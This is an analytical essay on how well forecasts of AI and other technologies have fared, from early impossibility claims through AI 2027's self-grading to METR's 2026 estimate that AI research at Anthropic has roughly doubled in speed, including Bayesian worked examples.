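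Congress once paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Newcomb's article defended the scientists who had called the idea absurd. They were right, though they are rarely quoted. Newcomb also argued that past wonders don't show that everything is possible, which was good reasoning even though he was wrong to apply it to flying machines.

According to Arthur C. Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Testing the law would require a list of everything such scientists have called impossible, including perpetual motion and the many other schemes that really were impossible.

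*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including Dreyfus's criticism. Careful case studies like these can show how an argument went wrong, but not how often arguments of that kind fail. To measure that, researchers have to collect predictions without first looking at how they turned out.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

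*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the year it gave for a 50% chance if it was a probability.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Whenever the prediction was made, the most common answer was around twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 34% were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, which Simon's twenty years would also fit. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions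 they could check, only 12 fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts did no better than anyone else rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. The column they used seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so some people, such as Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

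| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers are small. The table cannot show which group was more accurate. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then was wrong, however good its reasoning.

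The collection also has a selection problem because, as MIRI pointed out, people who thought AI was close were probably more likely to publish a prediction. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, their answers suggested that most didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. Published predictions may therefore make the field look more overexcited than it was.

Armstrong and Sotala's paper makes a useful distinction between grind and insight. Grind is progress from steady work and money, such as the growing number of transistors on a chip, and people can predict it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and is much harder to predict. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. They thought the problem's age suggested that a proof was not imminent, but that any estimate of its date would need very wide margins.

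By 1903, powered flight mostly needed sustained work on known ideas, whereas the nuclear chain reaction still needed a discovery in 1933. Simon treated AI as a problem that sustained work would solve, when it needed new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala advised people to trust a forecast based on sustained work only if the forecaster can show that no further insight is necessary.

### Forecasts over decades

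In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of long-range forecasts in general (at least ten years ahead) and found it hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate "reliable" was. Others were precise but difficult to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have a million people by 2000. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare their forecasts with.

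Missing probabilities can change the verdict completely. In 2002 Albright judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thought Kahn and Wiener had been badly overconfident, because he took them to be 90–95% sure of each one. At 95%, their Brier score would be

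0.45 × 0.05² + 0.55 × 0.95² ≈ 0.50

This is twice as bad as answering 50% every time. If the book's authors had given each forecast a 45% chance, the same hits and misses would have scored about 0.25. The book could therefore be a respectable list of possibilities or a very poor set of predictions, depending on how sure they were.

Tetlock's studies of political forecasts avoid most of these problems, because he asked precise questions with fixed answers and recorded probabilities. But when he published the main results in 2005, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Muehlhauser noted that accuracy had only declined towards chance, and by less than he had expected, though people often cite Tetlock's work as showing that experts do no better than chance after five years.

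In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage.

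Long-range forecasting skill exists for some questions, but the results depend on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. If Kokotajlo is right, transformative AI is also nearly the opposite of a slow-moving variable.

### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

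Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted futurists who were not famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and excluded their fiction. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched 475 documents, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for something no trend pointed to.

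The next table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left out the ambiguous cases and near misses when he calculated the share that were correct. The last column adds a stricter calculation that counts both groups as wrong.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Difficult ones correct | Share correct | Stricter share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 10 of 21 | 44% | 35% |
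| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 14 of 24 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 1 of 17 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also expected ballets to be shown on three-dimensional television inside transparent cubes. Karnofsky considered Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor. He argued that today's AI forecasters put in much more work than these writers, and that even a record like theirs would justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

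The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict on a different group, the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia. Most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among those he could score, Patrick Dixon did best with 10% correct, while Kurzweil got 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu objected that Karnofsky had dropped near misses instead of counting them as misses, and that Arb had marked as correct some statements that hardly predicted anything.

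The table shows that near misses explain little of the gap, since all three writers still score 28% or more when every doubtful case is counted as wrong. The rest must come from the choice of people, how bold their predictions were, and how generously each scorer read vague sentences. Neither scorer had a baseline for what a sensible person at the time would have expected, so the percentages don't show how much skill the predictions took.

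Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, which volunteers had rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reported that 52% were plainly false and that false or weakly false ones outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu replied that these figures pooled all the votes, although different people had rated different predictions. When he averaged the votes for each prediction, only three of 105 came out as true. His test is harsh, because a single dissenting vote can pull an average away from "true". By both methods, Kurzweil was wrong far more often than right.

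Luu argued more broadly that stating probabilities doesn't improve a forecast if its most important number is a guess. He thought accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and studied their own mistakes. This is plausible, and he compared the futurists with several people in the software industry who had done much better. But he had chosen the software people from memory because he thought they had good records, and he acknowledged the risk of bias.

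### Applying the history to AI

The four disputes can't be used to estimate the probability of transformative AI. Bold leaps succeeded in two of the three that ended, flight and the chain reaction. Even if those three were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Studies of larger samples don't provide a probability either, because their results depend heavily on the questions and the scoring.

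The disputes are more useful for checking arguments. Newcomb's law of size applied only to enlarged copies of one machine, Smalley's objection to assemblers with fingers, and Dreyfus's to programs with written rules. An argument that AI can't do something may likewise apply only to today's language models. People who expect transformative AI also need to say which remaining steps just take more work and which still need a discovery, since Simon mistakenly assumed that no discoveries were left to make.

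With flight and the chain reaction, people could also use physics to work out what result would be enough. An engine needed enough power for its weight, and a chain reaction needed k to be above 1. The closest equivalent for AI is whether each round of AI research makes the next one faster or slower, but forecasters haven't agreed how to measure that or how much acceleration would be enough.

Even a correct understanding of how a technology would work may be little help in predicting when it will be built. Szilard understood in 1933 how a chain reaction would work, but he could not have known that achieving one would take nine years. Clarke thought that harnessing atomic energy might have taken most of a century without the pressure of war.

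## How forecasts of AI made since 2021 have turned out

Many forecasters since 2021 have named a test, a date and a probability, which makes their AI forecasts easier to score than most older ones. The forecasts whose dates have passed covered only a few years, and none was about transformative AI. They mostly show which forecasters expected AI to improve as fast as it has.

### The 2022 tournament

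By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

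| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four questions, but they thought each result less likely than not. The last column is the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. If the four results were independent, somebody who began by trusting the groups equally could multiply the ratios:

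2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but they are far from it. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which probably explains most of each of the four surprises. Together, the four surprises count for more than any one of them, but for much less than 65.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both measures, so their greater accuracy on AI may come partly from expecting more of new technology in general.

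Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, despite spending weeks on the tournament, usually failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. The questions suited these rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

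### An olympiad forecast from 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano had put probabilities on the same medal a year earlier. They had been arguing about how suddenly AI would advance and wanted a prediction they could score. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold by 2025 and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests by then. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance.

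AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. Yudkowsky had given this result a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano at first suggested that people who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more sensible, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

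Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would affect his other forecasts, which forecasters rarely do. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That moves the odds from 1:3 to about 2:3, so he was treating the medal as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2. He also expected to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He expected to change these forecasts less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems.

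That is roughly what happened. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and failed to solve the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With slightly different problems, the same systems might have missed gold. The medal was therefore a fair way to settle the forecast but a poor measure of how good AI had become at mathematics.

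### Famous problems

Forecasts about unsolved problems were much less accurate. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about AI progress. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, as Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The survey was also run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

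In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). By 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians were gathering in a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

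A median of 2054 does not mean that the researchers ruled out 2026. If somebody thinks there is a 50% chance of an event within 30 years, and that it is equally likely in every year that it hasn't yet happened, the chance of seeing it in the first two years is

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

A forecaster who gave the event a 40% chance would deserve about nine times as much credit on this question as one who gave it 4.5%, though events with a 4.5% probability do sometimes happen.

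The wording of the question matters too. Alpöge steered the search himself, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial late suggestion, so a strict reader might say that they solved the problem together. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, avoided this difficulty by also counting substantial help from AI. Its experts gave such a result a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Bazir. That forecast was considerably better than the 2024 survey's.

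Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and expects AI to advance quickly, had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with original ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, in a forecast he made in July 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

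### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have done better when predicting only one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to an online survey with the year-end scores. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and for simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software (88% forecast, 81% actual).

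These errors include both overestimates and underestimates, so they don't suggest a strong general bias. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half and expected the public to take more notice of AI than it did.

Progress in 2026 surprised people more. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and those of other panelists.

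| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panelists) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
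| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were already higher than most people's. Other panelists disagreed widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

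Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When a low score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects 12% to follow 10% will guess far too low.

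This complicates the tournament's lesson about simple extrapolation, because the method looks mechanical only after someone has chosen which trend to extend and how. In 2025 a forecaster had to choose between a slow trend and a fast one, and between adding points and multiplying them.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This ranking is believable for the 18 months he covers, but progress was unusually fast in that period. If progress had stalled, the forecasters who expected the least would probably have scored best.

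LEAP's experts and superforecasters both responded to these results by predicting more impact from AI in an April and May 2026 survey than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

### Two scenarios by Kokotajlo

Unlike most people who reason far ahead, Kokotajlo has left predictions that others can check, because he has twice published a year-by-year account of what he expected.

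Kokotajlo posted the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that, was by then working with Kokotajlo on the sequel, so he was not a neutral judge. The post also had clear misses. For example, it anticipated powerful AI propaganda, but the blog Second Thoughts quotes one of the sequel's authors as conceding that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo attached few probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can score the post as a whole. It was still a very good description of a fast-moving field, written four years early.

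The sequel, AI 2027, contained many more numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, and they have since graded it themselves.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
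| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) combines such results by estimating how fast each measure is moving compared with the scenario. If something was due after two months and took six, its pace is about a third. The paper puts overall progress in February 2026 at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening in 2027.

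The 65% figure is less certain than it looks. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, they got 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, had found reality only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025. Reality had taken six months to cover five months of the scenario, a pace of 83%. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their own figure to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them.

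AI 2027 overestimated the speed of AI progress, but by less than most other forecasts underestimated it. It was less accurate about how people would respond. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects and put far more effort into acquiring chips by mid-2026, but its authors saw no sign that China had done so. It also overestimated the leading company's security, and its largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention.

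The scenario's most important measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, but it is also the hardest to grade because nobody can observe it directly, as one of the scenario's authors explained on Second Thoughts. In February, this speedup was well behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it had been in April 2025. In November, METR published an estimate for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

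If METR is right, the scenario underestimated AI progress, even though its forecasters have a reputation for overestimating it. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end of that range progress would again be slower than the scenario predicted, so this forecast is best left ungraded for now.

### Company leaders

AI company leaders have made some of the boldest forecasts, usually without giving a probability. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September, and only one, that AI would win olympiad gold, had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to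 join the workforce.

Some of these predictions came true late. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but it reached that point after Amodei's deadline. The agents Altman predicted were slow to gain users for most of 2025, but by April 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Musk's prediction was wrong.

The ledger covers the most prominent predictions, so its success rate of one in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. Todd looked at a wider set and suggested a correction, because events that leaders predicted in six months usually took six to 18 months. This correction is useful for short forecasts, where it would have been more accurate than either believing the leaders or ignoring them. It helps less with long forecasts, because a prediction of five years becomes a range of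 five to 15, which covers most of the range over which serious forecasters already disagree.

### What cautious forecasters got right

People who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by now have been right. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, although it had beaten most forecasts of what it could do.

Cautious forecasters deserve credit for predicting that AI would have small economic effects by 2026, but this gives them little advantage over their opponents, many of whom predicted the same thing. Todd, for example, thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and still expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". If both sides gave small effects by 2026 a probability of around 90%, the likelihood ratio for that outcome is about 1.

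Both sides can be partly right about revenue. AI companies' sales have grown faster than nearly everyone expected, and faster than AI 2027 predicted. But sales of $100 billion a year are only about 0.1% of the world economy, and they could double three times and still be less than 1%.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve and overestimate how quickly institutions and the public would react. This fits both Narayanan's view that organisations are the bottleneck and Kokotajlo's view that the large effects come only after AI can do most AI research. Distinguishing between them would require seeing what happens to the economy after that point.

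Narayanan and others who stress slow adoption have published fewer forecasts with dates and probabilities, so there are fewer to check. A forecast that change will take decades can also hardly be proved wrong within five years.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

The tournament's most accurate short-range forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about the long run than the least accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the 169 participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

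The test could have missed a weak link, because with 169 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. The accuracy scores also combined AI with hydrogen, nuclear weapons and many other topics, and they differed little between groups. A test with many more AI questions, and no others, might find a link. Four surprising results that all have much the same cause are too few to reveal one.

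Suppose, though, that skill at forecasting the olympiad did carry over to forecasting extinction. Somebody who trusts both groups equally could average the median AI expert's 3% and the median superforecaster's 0.38%, which gives 1.7%. The olympiad result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7, so their share of the weight rises from 50% to 79%. The new average is

0.79 × 3% + 0.21 × 0.38% ≈ 2.4%

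Even relying entirely on the experts would raise the average only to 3%. For a year of explosive growth before 2100, the same calculation raises the average of the final medians, 25% and 2.5%, from about 14% to 20%. The scores make more difference for growth because the groups' figures are further apart in percentage points, but most of the uncertainty remains.

The subject matter is a bigger obstacle than the sample size. Nearly all the forecasts that have come due are about AI's test scores and revenue, while long-run disagreements are about whether AI research will keep speeding itself up, how quickly companies would use the results, and whether humans would stay in control. A superforecaster who was wrong about the olympiad has good reason to expect capable AI sooner, but can still believe that people will keep control of it. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought that AI would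 probably outdo humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100.

Close colleagues can watch the same forecasts come due and still disagree. In August 2026 a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for TED-AI had not drawn closer together, although they share a model and see the same data. In the discussion of his and his colleagues' forecast, Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". METR's November report, which bears directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research, finally led the whole group to expect SAR in 2027, but they still disagreed about TED-AI.

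## What evidence could change minds before the technology exists

METR's November report brought the views of Kokotajlo's group on SAR closer together, but that doesn't mean it favours his side of the wider dispute. As with the olympiad medal, evidence favours one view over another only if the people who hold them gave it different probabilities beforehand. They need to state those probabilities before the result comes in, because people can make almost anything fit their views afterwards.

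### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the records included the date each model became available to most employees, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

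The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later progress look faster.

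When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, in which case 1.9 overestimates the speed-up, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Their guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

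The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Publishing it might not have ended the argument, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can treat the benchmark trend as close to a demonstrated fact, with wide error margins. The 80% figure is an intuitive leap, though the people who made it had seen far more evidence than their readers.

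### A surprise to fast and slow forecasters alike

If AI causes 80% of a doubling in speed, AI alone makes progress about 2^0.8, or 1.7, times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the probability of such a large speed-up was below 4%. A 4% chance is odds of 1:24, so someone who fully trusted the model would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 24 to conclude that the speed-up was probably that large. METR's estimate is hardly that strong, because METR would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast. A likelihood ratio of 6, for example, would raise the odds to 6:24, a probability of 20%.

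Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model had been wrong, which is reasonable when something so improbable seems to have happened. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm answer. They kept using the model, but only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In these, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028.

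The rough agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic, directly or through METR. An error in those data could move several of the dates together.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a research speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress and barely changed his mind. Most people who expect change to take decades have not published a figure for how much AI would speed up research by now, so nobody can check their forecasts against the result. METR's study is therefore good evidence against forecasts like Greenblatt's, but much weaker evidence about whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right.

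### Faster researchers or more experiments

The study matters more if AI has made Anthropic's researchers dramatically more productive, and less if they have simply been running more experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explained why doubling the pace of overall progress could require making researchers much more than twice as productive.

AI improves through better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress is the square root of their product, so if experiments stay fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumed a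 speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thought the uplift needed might now be around 10x. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had reported about 12x.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that this assumes experimental compute stayed on its old trend. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli used a model by Greenblatt in which

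speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

The table shows how much uplift researchers would need for software to improve 2.5 times as fast, depending on how far experimental compute has risen above its trend. It doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, which would raise every figure in the right-hand column.

| Experimental compute compared with its trend | Labour uplift needed |
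|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3x |
| Twice the trend | 3.0x |
| 2.5 times the trend | 2.5x |

Extra chips for experiments could therefore halve the uplift needed to explain METR's result. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the credit between AI and experimental compute in proportion to the two exponents, which lowers AI's share from 80% to 44% (55% of 80%). The next table shows how much AI alone would be speeding up progress under each reading.

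| Overall speed-up | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (would not surprise METR) | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2x (METR's main judgment) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3x (would not surprise METR) | 2.4x | 1.6x |

At 1.4x, AI would still be slightly ahead of Greenblatt's prediction for the year, but there would be much less for the AI Futures Model to explain.

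However, Tadepalli inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it. Chips may also become more expensive as a company tries to buy more, as Tadepalli acknowledged, which would limit how many Anthropic added. And if Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction between this indirect effect and a direct one matters mainly for predicting future progress, because Erdil's crux is whether progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. A speed-up that needed many more chips is weak evidence that it can.

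The staff reports of uplift are open to a more direct challenge. By the same model, a researcher whom AI made seven times as fast should rather lose 91% of the company's experimental compute than lose the AI. At 12x, the figure is 95%. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use the latest AI in place of GPT-5.2. That implies an uplift of

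(1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 1.3

When asked about headcount, they said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies about the same uplift. On its own, an uplift of 1.3x would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

This is good evidence against 12x, but it doesn't measure AI's whole contribution, because OpenAI's researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2x. Twice the labour with twice the experiments would double the speed of software progress and make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, well within METR's range. The two companies may also differ.

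Both surveys ask people to estimate something they cannot easily observe. In May, METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It treated the Slack polls the same way. The doubling in the benchmark trend doesn't depend on them, so rejecting the 12x figure removes some support for Cotra's reading but doesn't affect METR's main finding.

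Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with those of its rivals, though many people thought its internal models were weaker. If help from AI determined which company was ahead, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. But as Tadepalli accepts, the models a company releases may be a poor guide to what it uses internally, so this evidence is weaker than the argument about experimental compute.

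### From automated research to danger

Tadepalli argued that even if AI caused the whole doubling, the study would provide no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research but doubt that this would soon produce expertise in everything else. A forecast of danger from rapid self-improvement depends on several such steps, and evidence for one step does not necessarily support the others.

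| Step | What to watch | If Kokotajlo is right | If change is slower | Could it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
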